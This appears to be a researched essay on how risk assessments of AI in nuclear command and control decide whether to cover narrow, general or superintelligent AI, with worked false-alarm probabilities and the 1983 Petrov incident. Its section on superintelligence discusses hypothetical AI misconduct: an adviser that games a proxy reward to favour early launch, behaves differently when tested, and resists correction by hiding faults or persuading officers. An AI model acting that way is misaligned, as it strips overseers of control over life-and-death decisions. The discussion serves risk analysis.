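# How risk assessments of AI in nuclear command, control and communications treat general and superintelligent AI

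## Nuclear command systems, risk assessment and the kinds of AI

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Most of what outsiders know about it concerns the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), American NC3 grew piecemeal from the 1950s on and by some estimates now comprises about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Much of the equipment is old, and the Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and replacing it to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

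Some of the replacements may use artificial intelligence (AI). General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. Researchers have begun to publish risk assessments of AI in NC3. Most of these deal with software that does one bounded task, and people in the field disagree over whether they should also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, while superintelligence would far exceed them.

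### One warning, from sensor to order

The design of NC3 has to meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe as the "always/never" rule in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch ordered by the president, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority.

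If an adversary fires a long-range missile, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of its engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM shortly afterwards tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

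The teams also look for confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Radars at five sites, including ones in Alaska and Greenland, have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. A solar reflection may resemble a rocket plume in infrared data, but it should not produce a missile track on radar. The check takes time, though, and a president under pressure could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

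*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a series of conferences, each with its own script, that officers hold as warning data come in. Participants assess the warning in the first, coordinate a response in the next as the signs of attack grow stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. More senior people join at each step. The president normally joins last, but in a massive surprise attack the STRATCOM commander or the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring the president in immediately. When a training tape caused a false warning at NORAD in 1979, the officers who met to assess the threat did not go on to a missile attack conference.

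The president alone makes the decision and needs nobody's approval. A military aide carries a briefcase with a book of strike options that planners prepare in advance and keep up to date. If none fits, STRATCOM can build a new option during the crisis, as long as it involves few weapons. A large new plan would take too long, partly because lawyers have to review it. Knight-Boyle cites experts who estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to choose.

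The president first confirms the order by proving his or her identity with a code on a card. The Pentagon centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which can go out within a minute. The message travels over several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. Missiles in silos can launch about two minutes after the order arrives, and those on submarines can launch after about fifteen. A squadron of 50 silo-based missiles has five two-officer crews. Each crew has one vote on the launch, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

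### Where software works already, and where AI might

Computers have handled parts of this chain since the late 1950s. The first such system was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence network that matched radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed interceptors towards them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) counts it as artificial intelligence by the standards of its day. Later radars filtered clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites recognised missile plumes against a bright background.

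Automation in NC3 is decades old, and the Soviet Union extended it beyond sensors. Its Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, reportedly automates part of the retaliation process, although how it works remains uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Russia has such a system because it does not trust its own people to use the weapons.

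Current proposals would use AI in most parts of the chain. The most familiar use is in strategic warning. Hays expects AI to help merge data from many sensors and to distinguish real launches from space debris or reflections, and the US Missile Defense Agency has tried algorithms that pick missile trajectories out of clutter. If such tools clarified the situation sooner, more people could confer for longer before the president had to decide.

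Decision support, which is further along, is software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. Hays compares it to a war game that runs in near real time and suggests how an adversary might answer a given move. Decision support overlaps with targeting. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, suggested in the ChinaTalk discussion that AI could help a president identify targets that matter little to the political objective or that another weapon has already destroyed. He pointed out that staff could hardly keep track of this by hand in a nuclear war.

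The remaining proposals attract less attention. AI could help maintain nuclear forces, which McDonnell and colleagues think could either raise or lower risk. It could also defend the networks by detecting jamming or intrusion and rerouting messages faster than an operator could. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents for that kind of defence, though not specifically for NC3.

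None of these proposals takes the launch decision away from the president. This principle is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take or approve a specified decision, and several nuclear-armed states have made official commitments of this kind. Because the requirement covers only the specified decision, a state could keep a person in charge of the launch decision and still let software decide which warnings reach that person, how much confidence is assigned to them, and which options are shown alongside them.

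A person in the loop may also be less of a safeguard than the phrase suggests because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who has seen a warning display prove right many times has little reason to doubt it when it is wrong, and very little time to do so. McDonnell and colleagues treat misplaced trust as one of several human problems. Others include operators using an AI tool badly or losing the skill to do the job without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a review of earlier work, therefore recommends that people not only give final approval but also be central to choosing the target, time and manner of use.

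### What a risk assessment does

A risk assessment is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, how likely and how bad that would be, and what would reduce the risk. For a program that classifies infrared signals, the hazard is that it mistakes a reflection for a launch. The likelihood is the chance that it does so and nobody catches the error. The consequence could range from a needless alert to a nuclear strike in response to a false alarm. The safeguards include the radar check, the conferences and a rule that no launch decision may rest on a single source.

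A small calculation shows why these parts need studying together. The probability that both sensors give a false alarm is the probability that the first errs, multiplied by the probability that the second errs *given that the first has*:

P(both err) = P(infrared errs) × P(radar errs | infrared errs)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two sensors errs on one night in a hundred. If the errors are independent, both will occur on the same night about once in 10,000 nights. If one AI system merges the two streams of data before anyone sees them, a fault in that system can corrupt both readings together. The chance of both being wrong on the same night may then rise towards one in a hundred, which would remove most of the protection that a second sensor provides. An assessor who examined each sensor separately would miss this, because the sensors themselves are as reliable as before.

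Real assessments of AI in NC3 can rarely be this tidy, because most of the likelihoods are unknown and there is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate them. The lack of data also affects developers of these systems, who will have to train their algorithms largely on simulated data, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

Assessors therefore rely on expert judgement. McDonnell and colleagues, who worked for the US State Department, reviewed the literature, tabulated how the United States, Russia and China use AI in nuclear operations, and outlined the forces that each might have around 2035. They then held two day-long workshops with specialists on how those forces might interact in a crisis. From this work they listed ways AI could raise nuclear risk, through technical faults, the ways people use it, and leaders' misjudgement of the military balance, and ways it could lower the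 risk, such as giving leaders more time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, instead graded applications one by one. According to the Future of Life Institute's review, the Initiative found that some applications might be stabilising on balance, especially in communications, but that the great majority had uncertain or destabilising effects.

### Three choices that fix the scope

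Before this work can start, the assessors have to set its scope by choosing which kinds of AI to consider, where to draw the boundary of the system, and how far ahead to look.

The period a risk assessment covers can exclude whole parts of NC3. Cortino and Murphy report that the US Air Force expects its next airborne command post to become operational in the mid to late 2030s. An assessment made in 2026 that looked five years ahead would end before the aircraft entered service, whereas the 2035 horizon used by McDonnell and colleagues comes close to the expected date.

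An assessment may cover only *integrated AI*, which is a working part of NC3, or also *external AI*, which affects NC3 from outside. The plume classifier is integrated, while an adversary's program for breaking into the warning network is external. Cortino and Murphy warn that such an intrusion could look like the start of an attack and might be blamed on the wrong country. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose scheme the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also includes influence operations against nuclear decision-makers under external AI.

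External AI might weaken a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, without touching its command network. It might do this by detecting missile submarines from faint signals picked up by satellites and undersea sensors. McGuire doubts that submarines can count on staying hidden over the next five to ten years, while Vaddi thinks the danger is not close. Although a government can refuse to install a program in its own command system, it has no such control over what a rival builds.

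That leaves the kinds of AI.

### Narrow, general-purpose, general and superintelligent AI

*Narrow AI* is a system built for a bounded task. The plume classifier can only use sensor data to classify a heat source as a missile or not.

A *general-purpose model* is an existing model that can perform many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each one, such as a large language model, which produces text in response to instructions. Vaddi imagined something like this inside NC3, where a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would combine intelligence reports and force data minutes faster than a staff could.

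*Artificial general intelligence* is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions differ mainly on how much work counts as "most" and how skilled the humans must be. In NC3, a single such system could do any job in STRATCOM's operations centre, including assessing the warning, drafting a new strike option, reviewing its legality and briefing the president.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. In nuclear command and control, an example might be a planning system whose advice officers could not check because they could not follow its reasoning.

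These four names refer to regions on a scale, with no sharp borders between them. Developers can add skills to a general-purpose model one at a time, and no single addition will clearly turn it into AGI. The labels also shift in meaning over time, as happened with the air-defence computers of the 1950s.

"Narrow" can also describe either what a system can do or what its owner uses it for. A language model that summarises warning reports for a duty officer has a narrow use, perhaps narrower than that of many older programs, but its ability is general, because the same model could compare strike options or draft a message to an ally if given a different instruction. Engineers would have to retrain the plume classifier on new data to give it a new job, whereas an operator might only have to type a sentence to give the language model one. Assessors will therefore classify the language model as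 narrow AI if they sort systems by use, but not if they sort them by ability.

There are four competing views on which of these kinds of AI an assessment of NC3 should cover. The first is that it should cover only narrow AI and exclude AGI and superintelligence, as Mishra and Reiner (2025) do in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The second is that it should also cover general and superintelligent AI, both inside and outside the command system. The third is that it should cover only narrow AI and the general-purpose models that exist today. The fourth is that its scope should be set by function, to include any kind of AI that can alter a warning, a decision or an order.

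## The case for assessing narrow AI only

The clearest example of an assessment that covers only narrow AI is a primer that Mishra and Reiner wrote for participants in a workshop on AI in NC3. They deliberately left out AGI and superintelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that brings technology companies and national security officials together, held the day-long workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025 and published the primer that September.

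The only reason given for limiting the workshop to narrow AI was to make it specific. Some of the best support for this choice comes from studies that don't argue for a narrow scope.

### The workshop and its primer

*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, a booklet of exercises from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a one-day event in which more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society took part. Participants had to consider how new kinds of AI in NC3 would affect deterrence and strategic stability over the next five years. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or build arms rapidly.

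The organisers built four imaginary futures by varying how far states bring AI into NC3 and what rules they agree on. In the "AI Stability Zone", states integrate AI deeply into NC3 but follow strict rules, adopted after AI hallucinations (confident outputs with no basis in fact) nearly led to nuclear use over Ukraine and Taiwan. In the "AI Arms Race", states have no shared rules and use software to update nuclear target lists in real time. In "Human-Controlled Stability", states limit AI to supporting jobs such as logistics and maintenance, although some people in the scenario suspect that it has spread to intelligence filtering and cyber defence. In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea press ahead with brittle systems that raise false alarms.

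For each future, participants examined strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising targets as a conflict unfolds). The organisers also asked them to list eight to ten decisions or events that would have to occur by 2030 for it to come about.

The four futures contain much the same software and differ in what governments do with it, since neither of the two uncertainties is how capable AI becomes. This is a sensible design for finding safeguards, because officials can debate whether software should recommend targets without first agreeing on what it will be able to do in 2030. But the workshop could not have shown that AGI is unimportant, because none of the futures included it.

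Mishra and Reiner write that they "deliberately did not consider" the effects of AGI or superintelligence, though they add that the potential for such advances is real, as are the implications for NC3. The exclusion is therefore a decision about one workshop's agenda, not a forecast that AGI is far off or a judgement that it would be harmless. Nor did it come from a lack of contact with people who worry about superintelligence, since one of the primer's reviewers was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning about it.

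The exclusion is hard to apply, though, because Mishra and Reiner never define AGI. Their glossary explains thirteen terms, including "scaling laws" and "sparse activation patterns", but not AGI or superintelligence. They do define narrow AI as systems for specific tasks that cannot transfer knowledge from one domain to another.

A few pages earlier, however, the primer asked participants to consider AI that had already moved beyond narrow AI to "generalized, and agentic tools". *Agentic* tools carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The primer forecasts that within four to five years, teams of such agents will combine intelligence from many sources and produce and compare courses of action within seconds. Such agents do not fit the definition of narrow AI. The AI that the primer excludes must therefore be more capable than these agents, but an assessor who wanted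 to copy the exclusion could not tell where the agents stop and AGI begins.

### What the second phase has changed

The Institute for Security and Technology announced a second phase of the project in December 2025. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) lists an executive committee and four working groups, which cover competition between states, views from other countries, technical development and trajectories, and norms and governance. The technical group is the most relevant change for scope, because the workshop had held the technology roughly constant and this group is assigned to study how the technology may develop.

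The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists Bourgon on both the executive committee and the technical group. The committee also includes two retired Air Force generals and several nuclear policy specialists. Eighty-three people took part in a plenary meeting in May 2026, and the institute plans to deliver its final recommendations by late 2026.

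Neither announcement mentions AGI or superintelligence, so the Institute for Security and Technology has neither repeated nor withdrawn the exclusion. It has covered a related subject, loss of control, in a report separate from the NC3 project, and in February 2026 it published an interview with the researchers behind that report. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Dividing the work this way is a reasonable defence of a narrow scope, provided that somebody eventually combines the two strands of research.

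### Other ways to draw the line

Two assessments from 2023 also concentrate on narrow systems, though neither expressly excludes general AI or superintelligence. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same institute, covers only machine learning and automation that were already available or likely to enter service soon. It acknowledges that longer-term developments might change its analysis.

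McDonnell and colleagues began with a much wider definition of AI: any ability of a computer to perform tasks that people associate with intelligent beings, from early programs that now look rudimentary to machine learning that is still an aspiration. This definition would include AGI. But they removed uses they thought infeasible or impractical from their list of AI uses for the nuclear forces of 2035, and they do not discuss AGI.

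McDonnell and colleagues come closest to considering general AI in a footnote. In the main text, they describe contemporary AI as narrow and brittle, and warn against forcing it onto unsuitable tasks. They add in the footnote that this problem may matter less if current efforts to build more flexible systems succeed. They therefore treat generality only as a possible cure for a weakness, and do not ask whether it might bring dangers of its own.

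| Assessment | AI covered | Period | AGI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | Machine learning and automation | Available or near-term | The scope statement does not name them, though the time limit leaves them out in practice |
| McDonnell and colleagues, 2023 | Any computer doing tasks that people associate with intelligent beings | To about 2035 | No discussion, although the definition would admit them |
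| Institute for Security and Technology, workshop scenarios, April 2025 | New AI in warning, targeting and decision support | Five years | Absent from all four futures |
| Mishra and Reiner, September 2025 | Narrow AI, with agentic tools added for discussion | Four to five years | Express exclusion, without a definition |
| Institute for Security and Technology, second phase, 2025–26 | Advanced AI tools and technical trajectories | Final recommendations due late 2026 | The announcements do not name them |

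Explicitly excluding AGI is more useful to readers than not mentioning it. Mishra and Reiner announced their choice, so anyone can dispute it. When an assessment with a 2035 horizon and a broad definition of AI does not mention AGI, readers cannot tell whether the researchers judged it unlikely, thought it irrelevant or never considered it.

### What is in NC3 now, and how far engineers can test it

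The simplest reason to assess only narrow AI is that the AI now in NC3 is narrow. According to Mishra and Reiner, it helps with jobs such as detecting launches, translating messages, predicting equipment failures and training operators. Missile-warning systems use rules to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to people who check it. At NORAD, a program called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. Nuclear planners have also favoured *deterministic* software, in which the same input always produces the same output, because they can trace and verify how it works. Large language models are less suitable because they can give different answers to the same question.

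Adoption has also been slow. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it has made some progress with AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Mishra and Reiner list several factors that could slow adoption further, including a shortage of military training data and how slowly armed forces change their doctrine.

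All this is a good reason to assess narrow AI first, but a weaker reason to assess only narrow AI, because the pace could change. Mishra and Reiner themselves point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, whereas STRATCOM now wants data scientists to help bring it into nuclear systems.

Narrow systems are also easier to test. A launch classifier has a known kind of input, a short list of possible outputs and a right answer in every case. Engineers can feed it thousands of recorded and simulated events and count the mistakes. They can't test a program that drafts strike options in quite the same way, because there is no agreed list of right answers to compare its drafts with.

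Narrow AI in NC3 does not yet have a reliable route to certification, in which an independent body confirms that a system meets a set standard. One of the Institute for Security and Technology's main findings from its own workshop was that no existing framework credibly handles the certification and verification of military AI, let alone AI in NC3. Participants in an exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran also complained about missing accuracy statistics and how little anyone discloses about military testing.

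A deeper problem is that wars and crises are rare, so nearly all the available data come from peacetime. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a decision-support program that has learned to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that has already killed thousands, an adversary who chooses a cyberattack over a missile strike may be trying to de-escalate. The program could pass every test on peacetime data and still recommend the wrong response. This weakens the case for assessing only narrow AI but doesn't defeat it, because assessors can at least specify what a narrow system should do and see which conditions they have failed to test.

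### Accidents that need no superintelligence

Many of the accidents that worry assessors involve ordinary software. In one case that McDonnell and colleagues describe, a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors because of a technical fault, and an AI program flags the lost contact as a likely attack. In another, a program monitoring an adversary's nuclear forces gives too much weight to a routine movement. A second program then uses that output in a strategic warning for the leadership, where the original mistake may be very hard to see.

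They also consider a state that uses AI to pass launch authority to its highest surviving official. If the state had also automated sending launch orders, a malfunction could lead to an unauthorised launch with little time to stop it. None of these programs would need advanced intelligence or goals of its own to be dangerous.

Sometimes the mistake would come from the meaning of a single word. McDonnell and colleagues describe a leader who asks a program whether there is evidence that an attack is "likely". If the program applies the word to any probability above 50%, it may answer yes at 55%, and the leader may think the probability is closer to 90%.

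The evidence on how far people would trust such tools is more mixed than the usual warnings about automation bias suggest. Wehsener and colleagues ran a table-top exercise in which specialists advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The exercise introduced AI in stages, first for individual tasks, then for merging data, then for decision support and finally for help with targeting. At one point the players also had to deal with attacks on the decision support. They placed more confidence in human sources than in machines.

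This distrust is the opposite of automation bias, which the players had named as a worry. A single exercise is not conclusive, particularly since AI researchers were present and kept asking difficult technical questions. Wehsener and colleagues think a group of decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. Too little trust can also be dangerous. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of commanders who make poor choices because they disbelieve a correct picture of the battlefield.

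Some players were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to collect data on its accuracy, but were not comfortable using it. Running the AI without using it may be hard in practice, because somebody will read any output that appears on a screen in an operations centre.

### Scarce attention and a shared question

Another argument for a narrow scope is that talk of machines seizing control draws attention away from the risk of human leaders receiving bad information. In the scheme McDonnell and colleagues use, one of the main routes to nuclear war is a decision by a leader who has poor information or misreads the situation. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* raises a similar concern about non-nuclear command systems, where manipulated or poor data can undermine decisions and heavy reliance on automated tools can weaken professional judgement.

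The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* makes the stronger claim that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, although its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation. If that is right, much of the necessary work is familiar: protecting data, checking sources and training staff to question what they see.

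The nuclear specialists who could do these assessments are already busy. Vaddi recalled in the ChinaTalk discussion that they tend to ask why they should take up AI at all when they have so many other problems, such as deciding how many more weapons the country needs. They might stop reading an assessment that opened with superintelligence.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that a warning about AGI would make busy readers take the subject less seriously, because this is a guess. The warning could just as well persuade an official to take the whole subject more seriously. The Atlantic Council's claim also comes from a study of decision support and autonomous battlefield systems, which cannot show that much more capable AI would bring no new kind of weakness.

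There is better evidence that a bounded question helps people from different professions work together. Wehsener and colleagues report that AI researchers in the table-top exercise doubted whether some of the fictional systems were realistic. The policy specialists distrusted the same systems because they found them hard to understand and could not tell whether they were realistic.

The two groups also used the word "explainability" differently. The researchers meant technical methods that reveal how a model arrives at an output, while the policy specialists meant having an expert who could tell them why the model produced it. Such a misunderstanding could do real damage in a crisis, and it surfaced because everyone was looking at the same concrete tools.

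One technical participant made a distinction that an operations centre could apply now. Staff can treat a program's suggestion that an attack may be coming as an idea to verify or as the verification itself. The code is the same in both cases, but the second use requires far higher reliability. Purpose also affected how players reacted to two targeting tools. They had few objections to a program for limiting casualties, but one that analysed the risk of escalation was much more controversial.

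The same group probably could not have produced a rule this precise for AGI, because its members would first have had to agree on what AGI was.

### What a narrow assessment can compute

An assessor can also calculate how likely a narrow system's warnings are to be correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program examines readings from a warning satellite and that one reading in ten million comes from a real attack. The program detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless reading in 100,000. When it raises an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is about 1%.

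Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The first two terms multiply to 0.99 × 0.0000001, or 0.000000099. The probability of an alarm from any cause is that number plus the probability of a false alarm, or about 0.0000101. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.0098, or roughly 1%.

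Ten million readings will include about one real attack, which the program will almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. So only one alarm in 101 is real. An officer who knows that the program "detects 99% of attacks" could easily believe that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, when the chance is about 1%.

Once the calculation exists, assessors can change one figure at a time and see which improvements are worth paying for.

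| Change to the example | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The program detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
| A crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor of equal quality also raises an alarm | 99.9% |
| The second sensor also raises an alarm, but half of the first sensor's false alarms fool it too | 2% |
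| The second, independent sensor sees nothing | 0.01% |

Better detection barely makes an alarm more credible, because the program already misses very little. Adding a second sensor helps far more if it is independent of the first. Shared faults remove nearly all of that benefit, as in the earlier two-sensor example.

Reducing false alarms is worthwhile, but making a program less likely to raise an alarm normally also makes it more likely to miss an attack. Wehsener and colleagues report that past false alarms have left the Russian military worried about missed attacks as well, so states might balance the two risks differently.

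### The false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union faced a similar situation on 26 September 1983. Its new satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed a rare alignment in which sunlight reflected off high clouds towards the satellites.

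Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars did not pick up any missiles either. This is the bottom row of the example's table, where one sensor raises an alarm and an independent one detects nothing. The small number of missiles was further evidence, but Petrov needed his knowledge of strategy to interpret it, and a program that recognises rocket plumes does not have that knowledge.

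The five reports all had the same cause, so together they were little stronger evidence of an attack than one. If Petrov had treated them as independent alarms in Bayes' theorem, using the figures above, he would have wrongly concluded that an attack was practically certain. A careful assessment of a narrow system might have revealed in advance that false alarms could share a cause, by asking under what lighting conditions the sensors fail and whether they then fail once or repeatedly.

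In the 1983 Soviet false alarm, an early-warning system built for a single task mistook sunlight for missile launches, and for several minutes the main safeguard was one officer's scepticism. The incident did not involve advanced AI.

The calculation needs a figure for how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds, and no engineer can measure that. If the satellite took one reading a minute, one attack in ten million readings would mean an attack about every 19 years. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the figure for an ordinary day is probably lower, which would make an alarm even less credible. The figure would be higher in a crisis. The false alarm of 1983, for example, came when relations with the United States were very tense, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. An assessor can show what follows from each assumption, but somebody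 with political judgement has to choose between them.

Testing also takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur no more than once in 100,000 readings, engineers would need about 300,000 harmless readings in a row without a false alarm. At one reading a minute, that would take about seven months. To make an alarm as likely to be real as false, they would have to reduce the rate to about one in ten million, and confirming that rate would take 57 years. Simulated data would speed up testing, but only if the simulation included unusual causes of false alarms, such as sunlight on high clouds.

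### Whether "narrow" still describes the tools

One objection is that the tools governments and researchers now discuss no longer fit the label "narrow", so an assessment of narrow AI covers outdated software.

The primer contains considerable support for this. Besides the agents that combine intelligence and compare courses of action, Mishra and Reiner cite military systems in which several AI components work together, including Israel's Lavender, which identifies potential targets, and Ukraine's Delta, which builds a shared picture of the battlefield. The near-misses in the workshop's first scenario come from hallucinations, a well-known failing of language models that rule-based launch detectors do not share, though they can also be wrong.

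The armed forces also use general-purpose models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, most parts of the US military now use Claude, a language model from Anthropic, every day, together with Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to analyse intelligence. This is not the same as using Claude in NC3, but the separation may not last, since Wehsener and colleagues warn that future nuclear command systems could be more closely linked to conventional ones. A summary that a language model wrote for a conventional headquarters could then end up in a nuclear warning without anyone having decided to put a language model into NC3.

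The best reply is to sort systems by their use and then restrict that use. For example, a language model might receive warning messages in a fixed format and be able to return only "launch", "no launch" or "unclear". It has no connection to other networks, and its owner has frozen it so that it cannot change after testing. Engineers can run a million messages through this system and count the errors, whatever else the model could do in another setting, and the calculation above would apply to it. Mishra and Reiner seem to have something like this in mind when they write that the AI tools in NC3 operate within tight parameters.

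The reply works for a system of that kind only if the restrictions are technical and engineers repeat the tests whenever someone installs a newer version of the model. A line in an operating manual will not stop a tired officer from typing a different question, and two versions with the same name may behave quite differently.

Restricting the agents in the primer to three labels would make them useless, because their value lies in producing plans that the staff had not thought of. Without that restriction, engineers again have no list of right answers to test against. Anyone who wants to defend a narrow scope must either drop those agents from the assessment or admit that it already covers general-purpose models. The institute will face the same choice in its second phase if it wants STRATCOM, one of its intended readers, to know which tools the recommendations apply to.

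## The case for including general and superintelligent AI

Most people who want assessments to cover AGI and superintelligence started from what very capable AI might do to relations between states, and their work discusses NC3 in only a few paragraphs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, complain that scholars of international relations have looked overwhelmingly at narrow AI. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may win it, it may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the technology. They call any analysis that ignores the last possibility "drastically incomplete".

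NC3 assessors who accepted this argument would have to study both general AI systems used inside the command chain and the contest over superintelligence outside it, which might give one nuclear power a reason to attack another. They would have to begin before anyone had built the technology.

### An adviser trained towards the wrong goal

The argument about loss of control applies even to a machine that is neither conscious nor hostile. In this literature, a system's "goal" is whatever result its training has made it tend to bring about. Developers reward outputs that look right, but the reward is a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers cannot be sure from that behaviour which goal the system has.

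Suppose a state wants a nuclear force that can ride out an attack. It trains a planning system to advise its nuclear commanders, and scores the system by how few of the state's missiles the enemy destroys in simulated attacks. An attack on a silo cannot destroy a missile that has already left it, so advice to launch early scores well. The system may learn to rate doubtful warnings as near-certain, and so favour launching on weak evidence.

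A narrow program could pick up the same habit, but testers would have a fair chance of finding it by giving the program a batch of doubtful warnings. A general system may be harder to catch. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during one. They also repeat a common argument in this literature, that power and resources help with almost any goal and that a system can't achieve any goal once it is switched off. A capable system might therefore resist correction by concealing the fault or talking officers out of fixing it, even though nobody trained it to do either.

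It would not need authority to launch anything, because it could steer the president through the warnings and options it supplied.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) imagined a similar case, in which a computer system reports an American attack to Russia's leaders with a detailed map of the missiles, and they believe it without knowing how it reached that conclusion. They could have questioned a human analyst about the reasoning and the data. Tegmark also thought that delegating a launch decision in advance would weaken a leader's inhibitions. A president who had to kill a friend to get the launch codes would hesitate more than one who only had to press a button, and one who had told a machine to follow protocol if something happened later would never have to order a launch.

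The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark led at the time, campaigns on the danger of losing control of AI, but neither of his nuclear examples involves a machine disobeying people. Other well-known warnings barely mention nuclear command. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that mentions nuclear war only as another risk on the scale of extinction from AI.

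In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a slower way to lose control, which doesn't require a hidden goal either. An armed force that refused to rely on AI would be no match for one that did, so each step towards reliance looks sensible when officers take it. Eventually the person in the loop is clicking "accept, accept, accept" because events move too fast for anything else. They are less concerned that humans approve every small engagement, but they insist on explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. They are writing about military command in general, although a nuclear launch would plainly be one of these attacks.

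Iskander Rehman gives the most specific account of superintelligence inside NC3, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy that he researched while at RAND. He starts from the fact that adversaries try to deceive each other's sensors, and may send false signals or corrupt the data from which a system learns. If the safeguards that keep a superintelligent system in line with its owner's intentions depend on how it perceives the world, a flood of false inputs could erode them. The system might then respond by becoming more autonomous and more defensive. Rehman suggests that nuclear powers may one day declare such systems off limits to tampering, for fear of what tampering might unleash. This is conjecture about machines that nobody has built, but assessors of narrow AI already examine what happens when an enemy feeds a system bad data.

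### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) dismisses much of this on political grounds. It argues that leaders trust their own judgment, and that a president who would not let a machine pick a Supreme Court justice would not let one decide to start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed handing over that decision would soon be out of office, and an autocrat would be even less willing to share the power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a nuclear launch. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

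There is little military demand for it either. AI helps armed forces find small, moving targets repeatedly over weeks of fighting, whereas most nuclear targets are large and planners have usually chosen them beforehand. US law also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

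These points make outright delegation unlikely in Washington and Beijing, but they are less reassuring about a government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Rehman quotes a North Korean declaration from 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the country's command system. Officers with standing orders could carry out that threat without any AI, so it shows a willingness to decide on a strike in advance more than an interest in AI.

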